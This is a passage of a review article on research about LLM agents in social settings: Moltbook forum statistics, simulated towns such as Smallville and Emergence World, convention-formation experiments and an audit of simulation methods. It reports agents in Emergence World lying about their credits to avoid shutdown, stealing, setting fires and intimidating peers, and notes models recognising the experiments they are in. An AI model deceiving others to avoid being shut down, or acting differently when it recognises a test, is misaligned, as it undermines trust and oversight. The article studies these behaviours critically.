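| Authors active in more than one of the five communities (%) | 33.8 | 0.5 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one author writes nearly everything. Moltbook was therefore much more unequal, and its authors moved between communities far more often. Site size may explain some of the difference in movement, since the five communities were a large part of the young Moltbook and a tiny part of Reddit. But when Goyal and colleagues took a Reddit sample with as many authors as Moltbook had, only about 2.4 percent of its most active authors wrote in several communities.

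Moltbook posts also used the word "I" 72 percent less often than Reddit posts, used words for negative emotions 64 percent less often, and contained almost no swearing. By these measures of style, the gap between the two sites was about equally wide in offmychest and technology, and narrower in philosophy and consciousness.

Offmychest stands out more clearly in how the two sites used the same words. For each community, Goyal and colleagues chose 15 central words, such as "grief" or "anxiety", and converted each use into numbers that represent its meaning in context. The distance between the average Moltbook use and the average Reddit use was 0.345 in offmychest, 0.236 in philosophy, 0.169 in technology, and about 0.08 in both consciousness and trading. So agents used words about trading in much the same way as people, but used words about personal troubles quite differently. This may be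 because people post in offmychest after something has happened to them, while agents post there because the community exists.

The communities' influence on how agents wrote was clearer among agents that stayed in one community. A classifier that guessed which of the five communities a text came from was right 60.3 percent of the time on Moltbook and 74.1 percent on Reddit. When the researchers kept only authors who wrote in a single community, accuracy on Moltbook rose to 80.2 percent, compared with 73.5 percent on Reddit.

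That could mean that the community's name and existing posts influenced the agents, or that someone who builds an agent to trade sends it only to the trading community. Moving the same agent from one community to another would help separate these explanations.

### Comments without conversations

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the whole site over its first 40 days, covering 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. In 85.6 percent of conversations, no comment received a reply. In 91.4 percent, the author of the post never came back to comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on one of the first agent's posts in only 3.3 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms.

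Agents also rarely downvoted posts. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and over 3 million upvotes, so downvotes made up less than 1 percent of votes, compared with 10 to 20 percent typically on Reddit. Having the button was not enough to make agents use it as people do. One likely reason is that post-training makes models agreeable, though the checklist also gave them no reason to judge one another's posts.

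However, Ayan found that 62.8 percent of the posts were financial transactions, not attempts to start a conversation. They used a scheme called MBC-20, which outside developers had introduced. A typical transaction was one line of code that claimed 100 units of a token called CLAW. An outside website read these posts and credited the tokens to the agents. About 64 percent of posting agents made only transaction posts, 33 percent made only ordinary posts, and fewer than 4 percent made both.

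The owners who set their agents up to collect tokens were using the forum as a public ledger, which explains why so many posts received no response. Only 8.2 percent of the transaction posts got a comment, compared with 61.3 percent of ordinary posts. Ayan suggests that mixing the two kinds of post also explains much of the low reciprocity in earlier studies, but reciprocity in the conversational part of the site is 2.69 percent, no higher than the figure Zerhoudi and colleagues give for the whole site.

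Agents' comments did relate to the posts they read, though. Ayan measured how similar comments were in meaning to the posts above them and found an average of 0.182, compared with 0.117 for randomly matched posts and comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether a comment supported, contradicted or rephrased the post, and their classifier found no such connection in 64.6 percent of cases. Both results can be true because a comment can be on topic without doing any of these things, such as "I love tomatoes" under a post about growing tomatoes. The classifier was also trained on human debates, so it may misclassify agents' comments.

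Automated accounts also skew the comment data. In Ayan's data, 3,504 posts attracted over half of all comments, mostly short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots. Any average over all comments therefore reflects a few scripts more than how a typical agent behaves in a forum.

### What changed when the checklist changed

Moltbook's instruction files offer a way to look at causes. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old copies from the Internet Archive and found six changes to the instructions. For each, they compared the site's activity in the week before with up to a week after:

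| Date (2026) | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, with 20 seconds between them | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Checklist runs every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts that received a comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | In their first 24 hours, agents may make 3 posts and 20 comments and create 1 community | Actions on an agent's first day: 32.9 to 4.0 |
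| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following others | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629; spam: 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist: answer replies first, upvote what you enjoy, do not post just because time has passed | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

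They conclude that hard limits changed what agents did, and that agents ignored softer guidance until it became a step in the checklist. For example, the skill file had always recommended upvoting, but the checklist did not include it, and 97.3 percent of comments received no upvotes. The checklist also did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts, and most never did.

This is a plausible account of how such agents work, since they carry out the checklist at every visit. But the comparisons support it less well than the researchers suggest, because all agents received each change at the same time, while other things were happening on the site.

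The limits on new agents show the problem. Before 8 February, a new agent averaged about 29 comments and 3.8 posts on its first day. Afterwards it averaged about 0.4 comments and 3.6 posts. A limit of 20 comments cannot explain a fall to less than one, and the average number of posts stayed above the supposed maximum of three. The token scheme is a better explanation, because agents that had come only to collect tokens had no reason to comment. Ayan counted 73,750 agents making their first post on 9 February, when 96 percent of posts were transactions.

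After the ban on cryptocurrency promotion, such posts fell by 83 percent, but the total number of posts was also falling. The share of cryptocurrency posts in the general community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues count the ban among the hard constraints, but the change they document is only a sentence in the skill file, so it is a stated norm rather than an enforced rule.

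The redesigned checklist is the closest thing to a test of whether a recommendation works once it becomes a step. After the redesign, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, and the share of conversations in which the author took part fell slightly, from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. The number of posts halved, but it had more than doubled just before, and there were only four days of data after the change. If the sentence about not posting without a reason caused the drop, then soft guidance can work very well when it appears in the checklist. Since agents fetch the checklist from Moltbook's server, the company could test this properly by sending the old version to half the agents.

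Some evidence suggests that agents pick up even casual wording from these files. The skill file suggested sharing something the agent had "helped your human with". *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that references to "my human" appeared in 17.2 percent of posts in the first days. A reader who did not know about the file could easily have taken the phrase for slang that agents had invented together.

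### Votes and community norms

On human platforms, newcomers learn how to behave from other people's reactions. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month and concluded that they respond to such reactions too. However, the evidence that they respond to rewards is weak.

For each agent, they found the post with the most upvotes and calculated the share of the agent's posts that came after it. They took a share above one half as a sign that success had made the agent post more. The average share ranged from about 60 percent for the most popular agents to about 35 percent for moderately popular ones.

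This share mostly reflects when the best post appeared. If an agent posts once a day for ten days and its third post is the most successful, it scores 70 percent even if the upvotes don't affect its behaviour. Popular agents may have had their best post early, when the site was attracting the most attention, and kept posting.

Feng and colleagues also found that 71 percent of agents wrote posts less similar to their profiles after their most successful post than before it. But similarity to profiles was declining anyway, from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by the seventh, and the researchers did not compare the drop after the most successful post with the change after a randomly chosen one.

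Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, did include that kind of comparison. They took ten posts by an agent, picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether its next ten posts were closer in meaning to the successful ones. The results were nearly the same when they shuffled the scores at random, so agents did not seem to learn from votes what to write about. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it either. These tests measured what agents wrote, not how often, so agents might still post more after a success, but nobody has shown that they do.

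The evidence for community norms is somewhat better. Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within 189 communities and used a language model to judge whether each group followed a recognisable convention. In 130 communities, at least one group did. They checked the model against a simple program that can identify token transactions with certainty, and the two agreed almost perfectly. But this was an easy test, because those posts are nearly identical lines of code. A repeated format is also not necessarily a norm in Leibo and colleagues' sense, because one script can produce it without anyone approving or disapproving.

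The complaints about the token scheme come closer to that sense. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the transactions, 305 of which were complaints, some in communities the transactions had not reached. One agent wrote that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning lines of code. These agents expressed disapproval of conduct that did not suit a forum, but it is less clear that this had any effect, and the agents behind the scheme were probably not reading the complaints.

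Other agents' behaviour did seem to affect how hostile agents were. Agents attacked each other in comments less often than Reddit users do, but 13.7 percent of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6 percent on other posts. The commenters may have been imitating the post, but a heated topic could also have provoked them and the author separately.

### Profiles and personality files

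Most Moltbook agents have a short public profile, but it predicts little about their behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile's topic. Feng and colleagues compared each agent's writing with its profile and set a threshold that 5 percent of random pairings would pass. Only 5.8 percent of posts and 11 percent of comments passed it. The token transactions, which match hardly any profile, probably account for part of this mismatch.

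Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. This was the Columbia experiment. They ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. All of them followed the same seven-step checklist. One agent had the default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other twelve each differed from it in one respect:

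| What varied | Agents | Words per post or comment | Communities used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default files) | 1 | 92 | 8 |
| Personality file | 4 | 9 to 261 | 4 to 9 |
| Language model | 4 | 96 to 216 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules and memory | 4 | 66 to 93 | 4 to 11 |

The personality file had the greatest effect on length and tone. An agent called Oracle, instructed to speak rarely and with certainty, averaged 9 words at a time, while one called Explainer averaged 261. An agent called Contrarian used phrases such as "I disagree" or "however" about three times as often per sentence as the default agent.

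The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. A public profile is often a tagline such as "AI assistant", and 62 percent of profiles describe the agent in terms of AI or technology. The personality file is a much longer text that enters the system prompt at the start of every session. Wilson's experiment also mostly measured how agents wrote, while the profile studies looked at what they wrote about and where. The personality file had no more influence on the number of communities than the operating rules or the model did. An agent can be consistently terse or argumentative and still post in "general", the community used in every example in Moltbook's skill file.

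Goyal and colleagues found the same kind of persistence across the site. A classifier using only eight features of style, such as sentence length, correctly identified a text's author 48.6 percent of the time when choosing among 50 agents, compared with 14.7 percent among 50 Reddit users.

Wilson and colleagues had only one agent for each setting, so some differences between settings may be due to chance or to what each agent happened to read. At every session, the agents in the personality group also received a prompt to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which directly instructed them to follow the file. The default agent received this prompt too, but the four agents used to test different language models did not, so comparing them with the default mixes the effect of the model with that of the prompt.

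### Agents or owners?

An owner can influence an agent in advance through its files, or tell it at any time what to post. In Moltbook's first days, people could also post without using an agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* recounts that security researchers found the site's database open to anyone, and that journalists showed a person could use it to post under any agent's name. According to the database, about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found that almost every X account in their data had exactly one agent, but they counted only agents with a linked account, and one person can hold several accounts.

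Li tried to detect owners' interventions from the timing of posts. An agent that acts only at its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who steps in will make the intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a value above 1. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of 7,807 agents with enough posts, 26.5 percent were classed as autonomous and 36.8 percent as under human influence.

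The method has a serious weakness, because the checklist does not require an agent to post at every visit. Suppose an agent visits at exactly equal intervals, never hears from its owner, and posts at a random fraction *p* of its visits. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *p*). If it posts at one visit in ten, the coefficient is 0.95, close to the range that is supposed to indicate a human. The agent would count as autonomous only if it posted at more than three visits out of four.

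Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing the opposite way. Of the 100 most active agents still posting at the end of their study, 99 were irregular, often acting several times within a minute and then pausing. No human types that fast, so the researchers take the pattern as a sign of scripts.

Li's best supporting evidence comes from a shutdown of about 44 hours at the start of February. Owners had to log their agents in again by hand, and 87.7 percent of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This fits the idea that irregular agents had attentive owners. But the shutdown also left a gap of nearly two days in the record of any agent that posted before and after it, which could itself make the agent look irregular.

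Timing is stronger evidence of coordination. Four accounts wrote 32.4 percent of the comments in Li's data, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. By far the most likely explanation is that one person was running a script.

Even a perfect test of timing could show only that nobody prompted an agent on a particular day. The agent would still be following a persona that its owner had written, so one instructed to be a prophet would preach at its scheduled times.

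### Role-play or something more

Moltbook became famous for a small part of what its agents wrote. They discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and talked about a secret language. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said it was "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

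Others suspected that humans had written the posts, and in some cases they were right. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that one dramatic post came from a person who had used the open database to write under an agent's name. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

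Li looked for the first post on each of six popular themes. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. The first manifesto against humanity came from an agent in the middle range, and the agents behind the other two posts had posted too little to classify. Li concludes that humans were overwhelmingly behind the viral stories, but given the problems with the timing measure, these six cases are suggestive at most. Li also argues that the founding post of Crustafarianism, which absurdly announced that 63 seats for prophets remained, reads like human creative writing, but language models can easily write that kind of thing.

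Knowing who started a theme also doesn't explain why other agents took it up. Li uses the length of posts and replies to estimate that human influence halves with every 0.65 levels of replies, which would mean that agents soon take a conversation in their own direction. But replies are shorter than posts whether Li attributes the thread to a human or to an autonomous agent. Length falls from 108 words in the opening post to 19 words two levels down in the human threads, and from 113 to 22 in the autonomous ones, so the drop doesn't show that human influence has faded.

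Role-play explains much of this material without assuming a hidden human or a new kind of mind. The setting puts a language model in the role of an AI among other AIs, on a forum that humans are watching, and the model's training text includes a great deal of science fiction about that situation. On the simulator account, such a scene would probably include talk of machine consciousness. Consistent with this, Goyal and colleagues found that agents used the central concepts of the consciousness community almost exactly as Reddit users did, which the researchers attribute to the amount of philosophy of mind in the models' training data. Consciousness, identity and memory together made up only 7.4 percent of the ordinary posts in Ayan's data.

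None of these studies can rule out that some agents had aims or experiences that their posts expressed. But the posts are poor evidence of this, because a model imitating such an agent would write the same things. Experimenters could learn more by placing agents on the site with known files that don't mention consciousness or religion, recording every prompt, and counting how often the agents raise these subjects before and after reading about them.

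## Simulated towns and agent communities over time

In a simulated town, unlike on Moltbook, researchers can write every biography, log every action and keep the same agents together for days. What one agent does on Monday can then affect how another treats it on Thursday, so the group could develop customs that nobody wrote into a prompt. It is hard to distinguish these customs from behaviour that the researchers supplied or that reflects what the language model had already learned about towns.

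### How Smallville worked

The best-known simulated town is Smallville, from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). It had 25 agents running on the ChatGPT of the time. Each agent started with a one-paragraph biography. One describes John Lin, a pharmacist who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and their son, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. A program stored each phrase of an agent's biography as a separate memory.

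The model couldn't read an agent's whole history before every action, so the program had to select from it. The program kept a list of everything the agent observed and scored each memory by adding three numbers between 0 and 1: how recently the agent had used the memory, how important the model had rated it, and how relevant it was to the current situation. When a neighbour asks an agent about the weekend, the memory of this morning's toast might score 0.9 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.0, and that of a two-day-old party invitation 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.2. If there is room for only one, the program puts the invitation in the prompt.

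Two or three times a day, when enough important things had happened, the model also read the agent's last 100 memories and drew conclusions, such as that a student was dedicated to his research. Park and colleagues call this reflection. The conclusions became memories too, and the agent used them to plan its day, first in outline and then in detail. It changed the plan when something unexpected happened.

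A hundred people ranked the agents' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full design ranked above versions without reflection, planning or memory, and above crowdworkers who answered in character. This shows that observers found the agents plausible, which is a lower standard than behaving as real townspeople would.

### What the researchers wrote in

Smallville is best known for a Valentine's Day party. Isabella, who runs the café, started the simulation intending to hold one there from 5 to 7 p.m., and Maria's biography included a crush on Klaus. Over two simulated days, Isabella invited friends and customers, Maria helped her decorate, and Maria asked Klaus to come. Twelve agents besides Isabella heard about the party, and five came. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but never planned to go.

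The researchers had therefore supplied the host, the place, the time and the romance. Much of the rest probably came from the model's training text, which must contain many Valentine's parties with decorations and nervous invitations. The spread of the news, however, arose from the agents' interactions. Park and colleagues traced each agent's knowledge of the party to an actual conversation, so this result is solid. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other also rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

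The agents' mistakes reveal more about the setting. The college dorm's bathroom held one person, but some agents walked in while it was occupied, apparently because the name "dorm bathroom" implied a room for several people. Park and colleagues suggest renaming it a "one-person bathroom". Other agents entered shops after closing time or started having lunch in the bar, which was meant for evenings. The agents were also oddly formal, even with their spouses, and too ready to cooperate, which the researchers attribute to the model's post-training.

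*Project Sid* (2024) tested whether agents would divide up work without being given different biographies. Thirty agents in the video game Minecraft received the same personality and the same goal of building an efficient village. Within 20 minutes they had taken on roles such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith. When the researchers removed the part of the program that tracked what other agents wanted, they no longer settled into distinct roles, so specialisation depended on interaction. But the available jobs largely came from the setting. The agents started with memories of a farm, a pasture and mineral deposits, and some became strategists when the goal was a martial village, or curators when it was an artistic one.

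### Five identical towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at Emergence AI (2026) kept the town the same and changed the language model. They ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Every town had the same ten roles, over 40 locations, a short constitution and a town hall where proposals passed with 70 percent support.

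Agents lost energy constantly and died if their energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by persuading others to vote for their achievements. They could also punch one another, steal credits or set buildings on fire. The prompts and tool descriptions called these acts illegal, but the program allowed them.

The crime counts below come from the company's own announcement, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the deceptions from the paper, which checked suspected lies against the town's records:

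| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 |

The Gemini and Grok towns both had roughly 46 crimes a day, and their totals differ mainly because the Grok town lasted only about four days. All the Gemini agents survived, so a high crime rate did not by itself make a town fail. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to stay alive, and they never voted.

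In most of the deceptions, an agent with unspent credits told others that it had none and was about to shut down. The Claude town's count is high partly because a lie told to five agents counted as five deceptions. Its 18 deceptions, and 11 further false statements that agents had declared to be experiments, came from only about six episodes.

In the Claude town, agents passed a dozen measures on the first day and eventually cast 332 votes, 98 percent of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues describe these first measures as spontaneous, but one of them, a tax on inactive agents, came close to being instructed. Flora, the resource strategist, proposed it, and Flora's role description included instructions to propose taxes and to aim for an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. The Claude agents' own contribution was their willingness to pass the tax.

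### What the five towns can show

The towns were identical, so the setting can't explain why one governed itself and another died out. A town hall and a constitution are evidently not enough to make agents behave like citizens. But nobody varied the setting, so the comparison doesn't show that it is unimportant.

This setting also encouraged some of the crime. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role called for "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's included "Take what you can". The arson tool's description reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could treat these lines as permission or follow the law, so the crime counts partly measure how each model resolved the contradiction. Running the towns again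 without these lines would show how much of the crime the lines caused.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times", without saying how many, and report one representative run of each. They say the overall pattern was consistent between runs but specific numbers varied. The difference between total collapse and full survival is therefore more trustworthy than the difference between 352 and 683 crimes. They also limited costs by using cheaper models instead of the companies' flagship models, which might have behaved differently.

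The company has an interest in the result as well. Fortune (2026) describes it as an enterprise AI startup, and it ends its announcement by arguing that training alone can't reliably constrain agents and that future systems need formally verified safety architectures. Dramatic failures help support that argument. But the company has released its prompts and logs, so outsiders can check its account.

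### Claude agents among other models

The paper reports that the two Claude agents in the mixed town broke the rules 3 times in 8,168 actions, and that one of them, Kade, committed all three violations. The most widely repeated finding is Emergence AI's much more alarming claim that these agents took up intimidation and theft, which suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

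Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. This looks more like retaliation against Flora than the adoption of a local custom, since Kade did not steal from anyone else. Kade had a clean record in the all-Claude town, but it took only 1,826 actions there. At its rate of offences in the mixed town, it would have had about a one in four chance of a clean record over that many actions. The other Claude agents in the all-Claude town were equally peaceful, but none of them had their homes burned down.

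The other models' agents are better evidence that the agents around an agent can affect its behaviour. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues think more law-abiding neighbours may have restrained them. But Grok agents held all ten roles in their own town and only three in the mixed one. Those three did not include the conflict mediator or the resource strategist, who were both involved in the Grok town's first fights. It would be fairer to compare the same three roles in both towns.

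An agent's role didn't determine its conduct either. The paper counts 237 violations in the mixed town, fewer than the 352 crimes in the announcement. Flora and Mira, the behaviour analyst, committed 216 of the 237. The conflict mediator, which also ran on Gemini, had the most openly aggressive role but committed only three.

The residents eventually voted on whether to remove Flora and Mira. The two had declared each other romantic partners, according to Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Flora voted against the proposal, but Mira cast the deciding vote for it. Crime in the mixed town levelled off late in the run. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but a simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents, including the two worst offenders, were gone by the end.

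### A village of personal agents

Agents that work for real people bring their owners' interests into the group. In June 2026, the organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long pop-up village in northern California, offered residents personal agents that could read the calendar, recommend events and approach other residents' agents. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports 239 agents. People initially used them mostly for practical questions, such as where dinner was. The agents identified 9,688 possible connections between residents and suggested 572. In 147 cases, both people accepted and started chatting.

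One resident built a public forum like Moltbook for the agents. The agents wrote 469 posts there, about two each, and worked on a "living constitution" for themselves. The setting made drafting a constitution fairly natural, although Huxiu calls it spontaneous. The agents represented villagers, and in another project residents wrote constitutions for AI personas that divided up a $10,000 community fund. Cosmos Institute does not report what the agents' constitution contained or whether it changed any agent's behaviour.

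Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that agents would form stable conventions within a week, such as how to introduce themselves or give credit, and that these would stay local to small groups. The later report has no measurements to test this. The closest thing to a local norm is a dispute that Huxiu describes, in which an agent called PoolParty proposed to package the forum's discussions and sell them. Other agents objected that this would turn a community's conversations into a commercial product. It isn't clear whether their idea of a community forum came from the village or from the models' training.

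Agents in the village also caused trouble together, even though each was serving its owner. They used up a shared supply of credits, and no custom of restraint developed in time to prevent it.

### Conventions that nobody brought along

Researchers who want to see a convention form from nothing need a choice with no right answer. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in Science Advances, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents choose letters of the alphabet. In each interaction, a program paired two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents saw only their own last five interactions and were not told that they belonged to a larger group.

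At first the agents rarely matched. Then one letter spread, and by about the fifteenth round every agent was using it in three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The payoffs rewarded matching, so some agreement was likely, but no agent had the goal of uniting the group and no prompt favoured a particular letter.

The choice of letter was partly biased, however. With only Q and M available, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first interaction, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so a test of single agents without any history would have found no preference. By the third interaction the figure was 56.3 percent, because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. If an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. If it had played Q against M and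 then M against Q, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Over many meetings, this small asymmetry pushed whole groups towards M.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent can overturn an established convention. Among the agents, the share needed ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. With Llama 3.1, groups that had settled on the weaker letter switched without any committed agents. So even when a convention forms locally, the model can determine its content and stability. These models are old, and agents might hold on to a custom with some moral weight more firmly than to a letter.

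### Fitting in with strangers

Most agents will join groups that already have customs, such as an office chat where everyone uses titles. Leibo and colleagues argue that newcomers learn what is appropriate from approval and disapproval. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) tested whether language models can do this in simulated group chats. Another model plays the other three or four members, who follow a norm that the tested agent never sees stated. In one chat, students respond to bad exam results with dark jokes, so sympathy is out of place. If the agent breaks the norm, the others react, perhaps with mockery or a direct complaint. Each of six models took part in 1,000 chats.

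The researchers counted how often a model backed down within three turns of such a reaction. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84.3 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7 percent, while the four other models ranged from 71.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B to 57.6 percent for Mistral Medium 3.1. Models backed down in 80.4 percent of cases after direct complaints and 61.4 percent after parody. An apology counted as backing down, though, so a model that apologises by habit could score well without working out what the group wanted.

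A second measure, which comes closer to capturing learning, compares how often the others had demonstrated the norm before an agent's first mistake with how many mistakes the agent made afterwards. For Claude and Gemini, more demonstrations went with fewer later mistakes (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The correlations for the other four models were close to zero. The negative correlations could arise partly because an agent that finds a norm easy makes its first mistake later, after more demonstrations, and also makes fewer mistakes afterwards.

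A norm from training and a norm learned from the group lead to the same behaviour until they conflict. Jacniacki and Bilski therefore used pairs of opposite norms, so that a habit that fits one group is a mistake in the other:

| Pair of norms | Followed the first (%) | Followed the second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First names or titles | 99.3 | 64.3 |
| Written replies or simple reactions | 97.1 | 82.6 |
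| Full answers or short ones | 91.3 | 81.7 |

The models seem to have relied partly on the group and partly on habit, with a strong preference for the friendly, thorough manner of a chatbot. The two columns would be about equal if they had relied only on the group, and the second would be much lower if they had relied only on habit. All six models, including the two that adapted best, had more trouble with titles than with first names. Each chat lasted at most eight turns, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would lose the habit after weeks in a formal office.

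## How far simulation results can be trusted

Suppose the agents in a simulated town use less water during a drought, and the researchers conclude that groups of agents learn to conserve shared resources. The result would be weak evidence for that conclusion if every agent's prompt described it as a considerate neighbour who never wastes water, or if the model recognised a classic experiment on shared resources and reproduced the behaviour described in textbooks. In both cases, the experimenter's design would have produced the result.

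Milder forms of both problems are common. One role description in Emergence World included the line "Take what you can". Models given only a payoff matrix mostly defected, as game theory courses teach.

### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 simulations with several agents, from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The name is an acronym for six criteria:

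| Criterion | What it requires | Studies that met it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4 |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to a summary the researcher wrote | 92.6 |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5 |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the result | 46.7 |
| Unawareness | Models cannot work out what the study is testing | 37.7 |
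| Realism | Researchers compare the result with data on people, not just with a theory | 36.1 |

Only 14 studies met all six. The percentages leave out studies that disclosed too little to judge, so the true rates are probably lower.

To test unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six current models and asked what the simulation was for. The models answered correctly in 65.2 percent of cases. They recognised about 95 percent of dictator and ultimatum games and 91 percent of public goods games, but only 62 percent of markets and 25 percent of open-ended societies. This is a problem for research on social labels, because the simple games that best isolate a label's effect, by keeping payoffs fixed, are also the ones models recognise most easily.

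The auditors argue that the problem grows as models improve, because older models recognised only 50.8 percent in a pilot. But the pilot covered 39 papers that were chosen differently, which could explain some of the increase.

To assess minimal control, the same six models judged whether each prompt contained anything that could steer agents towards the reported behaviour. An instruction breaks this criterion if the simulation could run without it but the result would probably disappear. On average, the models flagged 50.6 percent of the prompts. This figure is less reliable than the one for recognition, because GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27 percent. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The models often flagged personality descriptions, which the reviewers saw as a legitimate way to make agents differ.

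### What changed without the hints

The auditors also reproduced five published simulations and then removed the features they considered faulty. The clearest example is a simulation of fake news in which 30 agents talked to one another over 20 rounds after two of them had received a false story. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing beliefs. With this instruction, 56.1 percent of agents believed the story at the end, compared with 32.8 percent without it. The instruction therefore produced much of the apparent gullibility.

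A prompt can also suppress a human-like result. In the telephone game, 15 agents pass a message along a chain, and the original prompt told them to do so "as accurately as possible". When the auditors removed that phrase, the messages drifted faster from their first version, as they do when people play.

The third reproduction concerned social balance, a theory that people avoid certain combinations of friends and enemies. For example, if Ana likes both Ben and Carl but they hate each other, the theory predicts that somebody's feelings will change. In the original simulation, three agents were told exactly who liked whom and asked for their new opinions. Their relationships ended up balanced in 60.7 percent of runs. In the redesigned version, the agents had different personalities and had to infer the relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced runs fell to 34.4 percent.

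The auditors conclude that the agents had been acting out a theory they recognised. But hiding the relationships removed information the agents needed as well as a clue to the theory. If Ana doesn't know that Ben and Carl are enemies, she has no reason to choose between them. The transcripts contain evidence that partly counters this objection. In the original version, agents often named the theory in their reasoning. In the new version, an agent with two friends who hated each other typically noticed the conflict and kept both friendships. A cleaner test would state the relationships openly in a setting that doesn't resemble the theory.

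Agents also followed the majority less often when they heard other agents' opinions in conversation than when they read how many had chosen each answer. The fifth result held, as a few agents in a growing social network still gathered a large share of the friendships when newcomers could no longer see how many friends everyone had.

These reproductions show that a few sentences can create or hide a social phenomenon, but they don't show how many published results would fail. The auditors picked studies that broke at least one of the two criteria on steering and recognition, so the studies are not a random sample. The reproductions also used old models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B.

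### Naming the experiment

The recognition rate in the audit doesn't show whether recognising an experiment changes what a model does. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this more directly with classic psychology experiments. The best known is Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which a participant compares the lengths of lines after several actors have given the same wrong answer. Participants repeat the actors' answer about a third of the time.

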